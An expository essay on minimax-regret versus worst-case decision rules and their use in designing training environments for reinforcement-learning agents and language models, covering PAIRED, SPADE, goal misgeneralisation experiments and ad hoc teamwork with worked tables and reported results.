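If the best payoff is the same in every environment, maximin payoff and minimax regret agree. Each policy's largest regret is then that common payoff minus the policy's guaranteed payoff, so the policy with the highest guarantee also minimizes the largest regret. According to Savage, Wald's written work always used payoff but treated problems where the two rules agree as typical. Savage had thought regret was Wald's idea until Wald disavowed it.

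Savage discusses another case, due to Hodges and Lehmann, in which the difference between environments comes from unavoidable chance. Someone watches n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability p of heads, and then announces a number p̂ between 0 and 1 as a forecast for the next toss. The fine is (1 − p̂)² if it lands heads and p̂² if it lands tails. The expected fine is:

(p − p̂)² + p(1 − p)

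Always announcing 1/2 gives an expected fine of exactly 1/4 for every p. No forecast can do better for a fair coin, so the worst-case rule announces 1/2 even if all the tosses were heads. But someone who knew p would still pay an expected fine of p(1 − p). Regret subtracts this amount, leaving only (p − p̂)² for a forecast of p̂. After 100 tosses, x of them heads, the minimax-regret rule announces (x + 5)/110. Its expected regret is about 0.0021 for every p, while the regret from always announcing 1/2 can be as high as 0.25.

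Minimax regret is still a worst-case rule, which is a drawback in this example. The usual estimate, x/100, has an expected regret of 0.0025 for a fair coin, slightly worse than the minimax estimate's 0.0021. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the usual estimate's expected regret is only 0.0009. Savage thinks most people would prefer the usual estimate in large samples, and considers this a valid objection to treating minimax regret as more than a rule of thumb.

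The two scores disagree in a less comfortable way in a case from Utah. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) uses records of juvenile offenders to compare confining all of them with confining none. Judges had confined 11% of the offenders. Within two years, 23% of those confined had committed no new offence, compared with 41% of the other 89%. If nothing is known about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, the proportion of all offenders who would commit no new offence in that time is between 0.025 and 0.915 if everyone is confined, and between 0.365 and 0.475 if no one is.

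The worst-case rule would confine no one, because the lowest possible success rate is 0.365 without confinement and 0.025 with it. Minimax regret would confine everyone, because the largest regret from doing so is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45, compared with 0.915 − 0.365 = 0.55 for confining no one. Judges had rarely used confinement, so little is known about how well it works. It could be far better than the alternative, and minimax regret gives weight to that possibility. Whether this is sensible or reckless depends on whether a success rate near 0.9 is believable. Minimax regret removes the influence of environments like D, but the analyst still has to decide which environments to include.

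A planner who could divide the offenders between the two sentences would split them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the formula for any two treatments, A and B, whose payoffs could independently lie anywhere between known limits L and U. The share assigned to B is:

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

The numerator is the largest regret from giving everyone A, and the other term in the denominator is the largest regret from giving everyone B. In Utah, 45% of offenders would not be confined, and the largest regret would fall to about 0.25. The worst-case rule depends only on L_A and L_B, so it would assign all offenders to the treatment with the higher limit.

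### Regret can be uninformative too

Minimax regret uses the data in the problems that Montiel Olea and colleagues study, but it does not always give a single rule. In one example, a government deciding whether to adopt a policy has estimates of the policy's effect in other countries. It assumes that the effects in any two countries differ by at most some constant C times the distance between the countries' characteristics. If C times the distance to the most similar country is below about 1.25 times the standard error of that country's estimate, the only minimax regret rule is to adopt the policy if a weighted average of the estimates is positive.

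Above that threshold, infinitely many rules minimize the largest regret, and simple cut-offs are not among them. In a case with realistic numbers, the effect at home could differ from the effect in the most similar country by up to 18.75 in either direction, and the standard error is 3.9. One minimax regret rule increases adoption in a straight line, from nobody at an estimate of about −18.75 to everybody at about 18.75. Another follows a cumulative normal curve and would give the policy to only about 90% of the population at the upper end. This tie is much milder than the one D creates, because both rules respond sensibly to the evidence, but the government still needs a criterion other than regret to choose between them.

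In other problems minimax regret fails as badly as the worst-case rule. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, consider a decision-maker who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the trial includes both treated and untreated patients, the largest regret is 1 for every rule, so all rules tie.

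The median shows how this happens. Suppose treatment succeeds slightly more than half the time, and no treatment succeeds slightly less than half the time. With successes scored 1 and failures 0, the median outcome is 1 with treatment and 0 without it. A finite trial can't reliably distinguish two success rates that are both so close to 1/2, so a rule that relies on the data will sometimes withhold treatment. If the success rate without treatment falls short of 1/2 by enough more than the rate with treatment exceeds it, even occasional mistakes pull the overall success rate below 1/2. The median falls to 0 and the regret is 1. (A rule that always treats does equally badly when the two success rates are swapped.)

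When the untreated quantile is known, Guggenberger and colleagues find that the minimax-regret rule is to treat no one if that quantile is above 1/2, and that treating everyone is a minimax-regret rule if it is below 1/2. Neither rule depends on the data, which was Savage's complaint about minimax applied to payoff. Manski lists a similar result by Stoye for average outcomes. If patients differ in a continuous characteristic, such as exact blood pressure, and results for one value give no information about any other, the minimax-regret rule does not depend on the trial data. This is less surprising, since no future patient will exactly match anyone in the trial.

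Savage claimed that the charge of ultra-pessimism does not apply to minimax regret. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputes this with an example in which the charge applies to minimax regret but not to minimax payoff. Savage's claim is therefore too strong in general, but it holds up better for the kind of problem that prompted it, where an environment is bad for every policy and the goal is a high average payoff.

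### Success wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues prove a more reassuring result about regret for agents that either reach a goal or fail to, and use it to motivate a training method. Suppose every payoff is either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max. The gap between the two groups, S_min − F_max, must be positive and larger than the spread of payoffs within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. Minimax regret then chooses such a policy.

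A policy that succeeds wherever it can has regret no larger than the spread among successes in solvable environments, and no larger than the spread among failures in unsolvable ones. Both spreads are smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where success was possible has regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't be the minimax regret choice. Unsolvable environments therefore don't stop minimax regret from choosing a policy that succeeds wherever it can, even if their payoffs are not exactly constant.

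The earlier example illustrates the theorem. One policy always earns 0, and the other earns 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule chose the policy that always earns 0. That policy has a regret of 100 in the first environment, while the other policy's largest regret is 1, so minimax regret chooses the other policy, which is the one that succeeds.

Without the condition on the gap, minimax regret can select a policy that fails in some environment even when another policy always succeeds. Suppose failure has a payoff of 0, policy A gets 10 in each of two environments, and policy B gets 100 in the first and 0 in the second. The successes range from 10 to 100, a spread of 90, while the gap between failure and the worst success is only 10. A's largest regret is 90 and B's is 10, so minimax regret selects B.

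Randomising can also make minimax regret favor unreliable behavior. Dennis and colleagues point out that maximising average payoff has this problem, since it can rank policies that sometimes fail above one that always succeeds. Suppose one policy earns 75 in each of five environments, while five others each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, each failing in a different one. The others average 80, so an agent maximising its average payoff would choose one of them. If the agent must commit to one policy, minimax regret selects the reliable one, because its largest regret is 25 and that of each other policy is 100. But an agent that picks among the other five with equal probability expects 80 in every environment, for a regret of only 20. Minimax regret would then select this lottery, although it fails one time in five. The theorem does not cover such lotteries, because mixing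 successes with failures can produce expected payoffs inside the gap or, as here, in the range of successes.

The assumption that one policy succeeds wherever success is possible is also demanding. In the maze, it requires the agent to find the goal without knowing the layout in advance. No such policy exists for the combination locks, since each lock opens to a different code and the agent has only one attempt.

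### An option that nobody takes

The best-known objection to minimax regret comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1954. Adding an option that the agent does not choose can change which of the others it does choose. Take L1 and L2 again and add a policy E that earns 0 in L1 and 0.8 in L2:

| Policy | Payoff in L1 | Payoff in L2 | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
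|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.8 | not available | 1.0 |

Without E, an agent minimizing its maximum regret chooses A. Adding E raises the best payoff in L2 from 0.6 to 0.8, so the regret of both A and B there increases by 0.2. A's largest regret rises to 0.6, while B's stays at 0.5 because it comes from L1. The agent therefore switches from A to B, even though E has the largest maximum regret of the three. Adding E also changes the choice when lotteries are allowed. The probability of playing A falls from 5/9 to 1/3, even though the best lottery never plays E.

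Savage compares this to telling a butcher that, since geese are available, one will have duck instead of chicken. Savage agrees that it would be absurd if the rule were meant to identify the best option, but says that nobody claims it does. In Savage's view, anyone who ranks options consistently and follows a few basic principles is in effect assigning probabilities to the environments. Minimax regret is a rule of thumb for people who have no such probabilities, or whose probabilities are too vague to use. By the 1972 edition, Savage had become more critical and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

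Savage also suggests an interpretation in which the reversal looks natural. Suppose each environment represents the opinion of one member of a group, and regret measures how far that member thinks the group's choice falls short. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. The availability of goose changes what some members feel they are giving up, even though the committee does not choose it.

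Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that obeying the axiom Chernoff relied on is not a virtue in itself. Manski also points out that a unique minimax regret rule is never dominated, so the switch from A to B does not lead the agent to a policy that is worse in one environment and no better in any other.

Going back to payoff would avoid Chernoff's objection, because a policy's guarantee doesn't depend on what else is available. But the worst-case rule has a different inconsistency, which E also demonstrates. Over L1 and L2, the rule ranks B above A. If each is replaced by a coin toss that gives the original policy on heads and E on tails, the mixture of A and E earns 0.5 in both environments, while the mixture of B and E earns 0.25 in L1 and 0.7 in L2. The rule now ranks the mixture with A higher, although E makes up half of each mixture. Minimax regret selects A over B,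 and it also selects the mixture with A when choosing between these two mixtures.

Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a good decision criterion should have and reports that none of the usual criteria has them all. Applying minimax regret repeatedly satisfies all eight, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

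How much Chernoff's objection matters depends on where the list of options comes from. If the list contains every policy the agent could follow, an analyst can add E only by giving the agent a new ability, so it is reasonable to expect more of the agent in L2. The objection is stronger when the analyst compares only a handful of policies, or estimates the best achievable payoff from another trained agent's performance. A different handful, or a more capable reference agent, would produce different regrets in the same environments and could reverse the choice between A and B.

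## Learned designers of training environments

With two or three environments, an analyst can read the best achievable payoff off a table and calculate every policy's regret exactly. Nobody can do that when the class contains every maze that fits on a grid, or every game that someone could write as a computer program. Researchers instead train a program to search the class for environments that expose the agent's weaknesses, and then train the agent on them. If the program searches for low payoffs, it soon finds environments like D. Searching for high regret removes the incentive to choose them, but it requires an estimate of the best achievable payoff, and errors in that estimate change what the agent learns.

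### Environments with free parameters

Dennis and colleagues named this approach *unsupervised environment design*. A developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or extra forces on a robot's joints. Each setting gives one ordinary environment, so the allowed settings determine the environment class. A designer is a rule that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over settings. The agent trains on environments drawn from that distribution, and as its policy changes, the designer returns a new distribution.

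Different designers correspond to different decision rules. *Domain randomisation* draws settings uniformly whatever the agent's policy is, which treats all environments as equally likely. A designer that picks the setting with the lowest payoff for the current policy implements the worst-case rule. Dennis and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with deterministic policies, almost any ranking of policies can be reproduced by some designer. The ranking need only place one policy above another if its worst payoff beats the other's best, and treat two policies as equal if both earn the same fixed payoff in every setting.

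In the maze experiments of 2020, the designer placed the agent, then the goal, and then one obstacle at a time, so it could wall off the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) later measured how strongly a payoff-minimising adversary favours walled-off goals. The adversary kept a store of the mazes in which the agent had scored lowest. In most of the training runs, about 80% of the stored mazes had an unreachable goal, compared with about 18% of the randomly generated mazes that made up most of the supply. Agents trained this way performed badly even in ordinary mazes. The researchers suspect that the agents hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from.

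### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues' alternative is PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent they want to train. The antagonist is a second agent, allied with the designer, whose score stands in for the best achievable payoff. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The designer chooses the parameters and builds an environment.
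2. The protagonist plays in it several times.
3. The antagonist plays in the same environment several times.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best payoff minus the protagonist's average payoff.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the designer walls off the goal, both agents and the designer score 0. The designer earns a reward only by building a maze in which the antagonist scores higher than the protagonist. If agents also score more for solving a maze faster, the designer's best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, because the antagonist scores higher in easier mazes. Once the protagonist has learned to solve mazes like that, the designer has to build harder ones to earn a reward.

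Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which none can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the designer and the antagonist can't gain by changing theirs together.

The worked table shows why that last condition matters. Suppose both agents play C, which earns 0.1 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 0 in D, and the designer picks D. Neither agent can do better in D by switching policies. The designer can't do better by switching to L1 or L2, because two agents with the same policy score the same everywhere. This is an equilibrium with an estimated regret of 0, yet C's true largest regret is 0.9. To uncover that regret, the designer must pick L1 and the antagonist must switch to A at the same time. D can therefore leave training stuck on a poor policy, even though it has no effect on the minimax regret ranking.

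Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This holds because the protagonist could always copy the antagonist, which would bring the estimated regret to 0. The guarantee means little if the antagonist performs badly, as in the example above, where the protagonist matches the antagonist perfectly and both do terribly.

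The experiments compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a payoff-minimising designer, which Dennis and colleagues created by removing the antagonist. The agents saw only the part of the maze near them. As training went on, only PAIRED's agents solved mazes with longer and longer paths. Dennis and colleagues then tested all the agents in mazes they had not trained on, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. Every method coped with simple layouts, although the payoff-minimising designer's agents did clearly worse when there were 50 scattered blocks. Two difficult layouts drawn by a person separated the methods:

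| Training method | Trials solved in "Labyrinth" | Trials solved in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Payoff-minimising designer | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's advantage is large, but its agents still failed most of the time.

In a second experiment, a designer applied extra turning forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. To make payoff minimisation workable, Dennis and colleagues first limited these forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds. From then on, the payoff-minimising designer held the robot's reward at zero. PAIRED's designer gained nothing from making the task impossible. The robot it trained also performed better when the researchers changed its mass and friction.

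A payoff-minimising designer can therefore work if someone limits its strength enough, but that person must know how strict the limits must be. PAIRED replaces these hand-set limits with a comparison between two agents.

### SPADE: a hint in place of the second agent

PAIRED's designer could only set parameters that its developers had chosen, such as the positions of walls or the forces on a robot's joints. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let a language model write the whole environment as a Python program, including its rules, scoring and how it changes after each action. The same model then plays the games it has written. In place of an antagonist, SPADE uses a hint of a few sentences for each environment. The model writes the hint after seeing the source code, which is hidden from the player, and is instructed to give the key insight without revealing the exact answer.

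The player attempts each environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. If r(e | h) is its average payoff in environment e with hint h, and r(e) its average payoff without one, the estimated regret is:

r(e | h) − r(e)

On a task the player has already mastered, both averages are high with or without the hint, so the gap is about 0. On an impossible task, no sequence of actions would succeed, so both averages are low and the gap is again about 0. D is the extreme case, where the two averages are identical whatever the hint contains. The gap is large only when the player fails alone and succeeds with the hint. In one of the games, about probing a fibre, the hint nearly revealed which pattern of probes to use, and the average payoff rose from 0 to 1. In another, about audio settings, the hint narrowed the range of values to search, and the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

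Liu and colleagues prove an equilibrium theorem for an idealised version of this game. Let R(π, e) be policy π's expected payoff in environment e without a hint, and let R*(e) be the highest such payoff among the policies that the training procedure could produce. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The designer produces only valid environments, meaning programs that run and whose results an external checker can score.
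- With the hint, every policy earns exactly R*(e) in every environment.
- For every policy, some other policy earns without hints, in all environments at once, what the original earns with them.

In any equilibrium where the player uses a single policy, the player then earns R*(e) in every valid environment and the designer earns 0. By the second assumption, the hint gap equals the player's true regret, R*(e) − R(π, e). By the third, the player could switch to a policy with no regret anywhere, so in equilibrium it has no regret in the environments the designer uses. It has no regret in any other valid environment either, because the designer could switch to that environment and earn more than 0.

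The theorem does not require the environments to be solvable, so D can stay in the class, but its assumptions are very strong. The second assumption requires even the least capable policy to become optimal as soon as it reads the hint. Together with the third, it implies that one policy is optimal in every environment without any hints, which is false for the combination locks and for L1 and L2 when the agent can't tell them apart. The theorem also treats the hints as fixed, whereas in SPADE the model that writes the environments also writes the hints. The theorem explains why the reward pushes training in a sensible direction, but we can conclude little from it about what training will achieve.

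The experiments also used a different reward. It gave a weight of 0.4 to the hint gap, with negative values raised to 0, and 0.6 to a difficulty score. That score was highest when the player won between 40% and 60% of its attempts without the hint, and it fell as the win rate moved further from that range. The difficulty score also rules out impossible tasks, since the player never wins them. But it makes another kind of payoff-constant environment rewarding again. A game decided by a fair coin toss has a win rate of 50% and a hint gap of 0, so it receives the full 0.6, while a task that the player never solves alone and always solves with the hint receives at most 0.4. The designer's instructions require that random guessing succeed less than 1% of the time, which should exclude coin tosses, but the reward does not exclude them.

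Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with roughly 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles. They compared SPADE with training on fixed collections of environments, of which the strongest was a set that people had written by hand:

| Model | Average score before training | Best fixed collection | SPADE |
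|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

The largest model's score on mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while its scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each. In a separate experiment, the designer wrote tasks in which the player had to use simulated software tools. On three tests of tool use, the largest model's scores rose from 62.0 to 75.9, from 49.0 to 54.7 and from 49.0 to 52.6.

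Liu and colleagues removed or replaced components one or two at a time to find out which mattered. Two of these components are separate from the reward: a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts, from which the designer reads a document before writing each environment, and a memory of earlier environments with high estimated regret, which it can consult.

| Version of the 30-billion model | Average score |
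|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Different designer reward ("learning potential") | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory | 53.2 |
| Fixed collection written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| No memory and no training of the designer | 40.5 |

Without the documents, the designer once wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Regret does not prevent this, because a game can expose the same weakness repeatedly.

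The last row is the most striking, because the model ended up almost 10 points worse than before it started. Liu and colleagues caution that this version lacks two components, so its gap from full SPADE can't be attributed to either. But the version with no memory and a trained designer scored 53.2, and the two differ only in whether the designer was trained. Training the designer was therefore worth about 13 points in the absence of memory. (These are the best scores each version reached on the benchmarks at any point in training, which flatters all of them.)

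Evidence for regret in particular is weaker. The "learning potential" reward is higher when the player's success rate in an environment is far from its recent average on similar tasks. It can be as high for a hopeless task as for a mastered one, a confusion that regret should prevent. Yet it achieved about 70% of SPADE's gain, falling 2.4 points short of the blend of regret and difficulty. Liu and colleagues did not test the difficulty score alone, so the hint gap's own contribution is unknown.

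Even with the full reward, the designer often missed its target. Late in training, the player's win rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of the environments.

### Finding rare situations that expose a wrong goal

Besides impossible environments, another reason to train on regret is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main example, a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. Nearly all the training mazes have the cheese in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always heads for that corner does almost as well as one that heads for the cheese, and the two behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else.

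Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes have the cheese outside the corner. A policy of always going to the corner loses at most 1 in these mazes and nothing in the others, so its average payoff is within α of the best possible. Training that stops anywhere within ε of the best average could therefore produce this policy whenever α ≤ ε, and more accurate training (a smaller ε) helps only once ε is below α. If, after training, a share β of the mazes have the cheese outside the corner and the policy loses more than C in each, its average payoff falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

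Minimax regret removes this dependence on how common the revealing mazes are. If the mouse sees the whole maze, a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and its largest regret is 0. Any policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and so in every mixture of mazes it might meet later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best for every possible mixture must be within ε of minimax regret.

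The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see which environment it is in. In the worked table, the best lottery plays A with probability 5/9 and has regret 2/9 in both L1 and L2. If the agent later meets only L1, it earns 7/9 when it could have earned 1. Training for minimax regret gives it no reason to close that gap, because doing so would raise its regret in L2.

The experiments used the corner task and two others. In one, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and in the other, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training mazes in the key task had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key was a waste of time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no revealing mazes and with only revealing mazes.

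The experiments compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, which both keep a store of the mazes with the highest estimated regret and train the agent on them. Robust prioritised level replay fills its store with randomly generated mazes. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored mazes, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. Each method used two estimates of the best achievable payoff. One was exact, computed by a program that found the best route, and the other was the highest payoff the agent had obtained in that maze.

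With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until revealing mazes made up about 10% of the training mazes in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method trained the mouse to pursue the right goal when 1% of the mazes were revealing. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. In the dish task, when revealing mazes were very rare, domain randomisation did worse even after 1.5 billion training steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

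An adversary can select only environments that it can sample or create by editing, so the regret-based methods also failed when no training maze was revealing and the edits could not create one. When the edits could move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even if the original supply contained no revealing mazes. The study also assumes that the reward is correct in these rare mazes, which may not be true when people specify rewards with ordinary situations in mind.

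The worst failure occurred in the key task, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used the highest payoff obtained so far as its estimate of the best possible payoff. Chests are scarce in the revealing mazes, so the mouse seldom earned a high payoff there by luck, and the estimate stayed far too low. Estimated regret was therefore small in the mazes where true regret was large, and the adversary did not select them more often. ACCEL's ability to multiply the mazes it selects appears to have made this worse. With the exact estimate, ACCEL was the most reliable method on this task.

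### Errors in estimated regret

Suppose a reference policy ρ stands in for the best one. It may be PAIRED's antagonist or the same agent with a hint. The estimated regret of policy π in environment μ is then:

U(ρ, μ) − U(π, μ) = R(π, μ) − R(ρ, μ)

The regret estimate equals the agent's true regret minus the reference policy's. It is exact when the reference policy is optimal, and otherwise too low by the reference policy's regret.

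If a maze is solvable but neither agent can solve it, both have a regret of 1 and the estimate is 0, the same as for a walled-off goal. A useless hint also makes the estimate 0, because the agent with the hint does no better than the agent without it. A misleading hint makes the estimate negative. Liu and colleagues observed negative estimates for long periods in their two smaller models, and only the largest model's estimate stayed positive. The smaller models still improved by more than 5 points, but the difficulty score was probably responsible for most of the improvement made while their average estimate was negative.

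A weak reference can also reverse the choice between policies. Suppose the antagonist has learned only B:

| Policy | Estimated regret in L1 | Estimated regret in L2 | Estimated regret in D | Largest estimate | True largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Choosing by true regret gives A, but choosing by the estimates gives B, because the antagonist's performance in L1 doesn't reveal how much B loses there. Dennis and colleagues worried about antagonists that stop improving and tried two remedies. One used the best performer in a population of agents as the reference, and the other made whichever of two agents was currently doing better the antagonist. Neither led to more complex mazes than ordinary PAIRED.

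Regret estimates can also be too high. PAIRED compares the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average. Dennis and colleagues found that this reduced noise, but it also rewards luck. In matching pennies against a fair coin, every policy has an expected payoff of 0, so true regret is 0. But if the antagonist plays four times, it wins at least once with probability 15/16, and its best payoff averages 0.875. The designer would receive that average reward for an environment in which the agent's actions don't affect its expected payoff. Using the highest payoff ever obtained has the same flaw, which gets worse with more attempts.

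SPADE compares averages, which avoids this bias, but 16 attempts is a small sample. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and the player wins half the time, chance alone gives the hint gap a standard deviation of about 0.18. Raising negative values to 0 then gives a hint with no effect an average estimated regret of about 0.07.

A hint can also be too good. If a game works like a combination lock and the hint reveals the code, the gap is real regret, but it stays large forever because the player has no way to learn the code by itself. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall when an adversary selects only environments of this kind.

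Some methods use no reference policy and estimate regret from the agent's own prediction errors. *TRACED* (2025) studies one such estimate, positive value loss, and bounds its error by a constant plus a multiple of how badly a learned model predicts the environment's next state. It then adds that multiple to the estimate, which is supposed to leave only the constant as error. This works only if the prediction part of the error equals its upper limit. If that part is 0, the correction introduces an error the size of the limit. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing approximations fail to identify challenging environments, and that this gets worse as environments grow. Their own approximation did better in tests, especially in large environments.

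If the designer overestimates the agent's regret, it wastes training on an environment where the agent has little to learn, but the lack of progress eventually shows. An underestimate is harder to notice because it removes the environment from training, so the agent's record contains no sign of the weakness. If both the agent and its reference fail, the developer cannot tell from their scores whether the task is impossible or just too hard for both.

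A known solution shows that an environment can be solved, but not that the player could work out the solution from what it sees. In the corner task, a shortest-path program shows which mazes can be solved. SPADE's instructions for simple games require the designer to include the correct answer in the program, which proves that some action succeeds and that the game is not payoff-constant. A combination lock with its code written inside would pass the same test, even though the player could not see the code.

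## Teammates that ignore or sabotage the agent

A teammate can become an obstacle at any moment, including in response to the agent's actions, whereas a wall around a goal is in place from the start. This matters in *ad hoc teamwork*, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met and can't agree on conventions with them beforehand. The agent doesn't control its teammates, although they share at least part of its goal. A developer who doesn't know who the teammates will be may want to prepare the agent for the worst of them, but the worst teammate may be one with whom no agent could succeed.

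### A worst-case distribution over partners

Villin and colleagues start with a finite set of ready-made partners. In a two-player game, the agent may meet any of these partners or a copy of itself. The usual training method gives every partner the same probability, which makes the agent good on average with that particular mix. Villin and colleagues let an adversary set the probabilities instead. Training starts with equal probabilities and then repeats two steps:

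1. The program estimates the agent's payoff with each partner and moves some probability towards the partners with whom it earns least.
2. The agent's policy takes a small step in the direction that most improves its average payoff under the current probabilities.

The minimax regret version shifts probability towards the partners with whom the agent's regret is largest. It requires more training, because the developer must first train a best response to every partner.

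If one of the partners works like D, step 1 moves all the probability to it, and step 2 then has nothing to improve. The regret version ignores such a partner. A team game in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) shows a milder form of the same difference. A flag deep in a basin gives the team a low payoff and low regret, and both are higher for a flag near a corridor. The adversary that minimises payoff therefore samples the basin flag, while the one that maximises regret samples the corridor flag.

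To use payoff safely, Villin and colleagues rely on their non-degenerative condition, that with every partner some two policies earn different payoffs. They derive a short lemma from it: with every partner, some policy has positive regret. Take two policies whose payoffs with partner σ differ, and call the better one π₁ and the other π₂. The best achievable payoff with σ is at least U(π₁, σ), so

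R(π₂, σ) ≥ U(π₁, σ) − U(π₂, σ) > 0

The converse is also true, because a policy with positive regret earns less than the best policy. The condition therefore excludes exactly the payoff-constant partners.

### A partner who is almost hopeless

Villin and colleagues conclude that the adversary can no longer minimise payoff trivially. But the lemma gives no lower limit on the regret, which could be tiny. Replace D with a nearly hopeless partner, N, with whom A earns 0 and B earns 0.001:

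| Policy | L1 | L2 | N | Guarantee | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

N satisfies the condition, because A and B earn different amounts with it. Yet N alone determines which of the two minimax chooses. Minimax would choose B even if A earned 1.0 in L2 as well as in L1, and it would choose A if their payoffs with N were swapped. The lottery that plays A one time in nine guaranteed 5/9 without N, but now guarantees about 0.0009, which is less than B does. Even C, which earns only 0.1 in L1 and L2, would be chosen over all of these if it earned 0.002 with N.

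N hardly affects minimax regret. A's regret with N is 0.001, far below its regret of 0.4 in L2, so an agent that must commit to A or B still chooses A.

N would also be almost as bad for training as D. Suppose each game with N ends in success or failure, and B succeeds once in 1,000 games. The adversary would make the agent practise almost entirely with N, and the agent would have to play about 1,000 games to see one success. To prevent this, the condition would have to require a minimum difference between policies, large enough for the agent to notice and for the developer to care about.

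### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues first tested their methods on the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could calculate everything exactly. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. The agent trained with copies of itself and with nine simple partners, such as one that always defects and one that copies the agent's previous move. The researchers then tested it with 512 new partners that behaved similarly to the original nine.

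| Training method | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff | Worst payoff, new partners | Largest regret, new partners | Average payoff, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin payoff | 3.00 | 9.00 | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 |
| Minimax regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 8.23 | 2.78 | 4.35 | 7.96 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.54 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 8.07 |
| Copies of itself only | 0.47 | 10.19 | 7.25 | 0.86 | 9.65 | 6.49 |
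| No training (random moves) | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.40 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

With the training partners, each of the first three methods did best on the measure it optimised. An agent trained only with copies of itself had a lower worst payoff than one that moved at random.

The maximin policy's largest regret, 9, occurs when it meets a copy of itself. The two copies defect throughout and earn 3 each, whereas two cooperators would have earned 12 each. No other policy with the same worst payoff can have a smaller largest regret, although Villin and colleagues suggest that one could. To earn 3 with a partner that always defects, a policy must defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does. Two copies of any such policy will therefore defect in all three rounds, and the regret will be 9. To lower its largest regret, the agent has to accept a lower guaranteed payoff, as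 the minimax regret policy did.

Villin and colleagues also prove that worst-case results approximately hold for new partners who resemble the training partners. Suppose every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, where distance is the total difference between their action probabilities in the situation where they differ most. In a game of T rounds with a largest reward of r, the agent's worst payoff is less than εT²r/2 below its worst payoff with the training partners. The corresponding limit for regret is twice as large.

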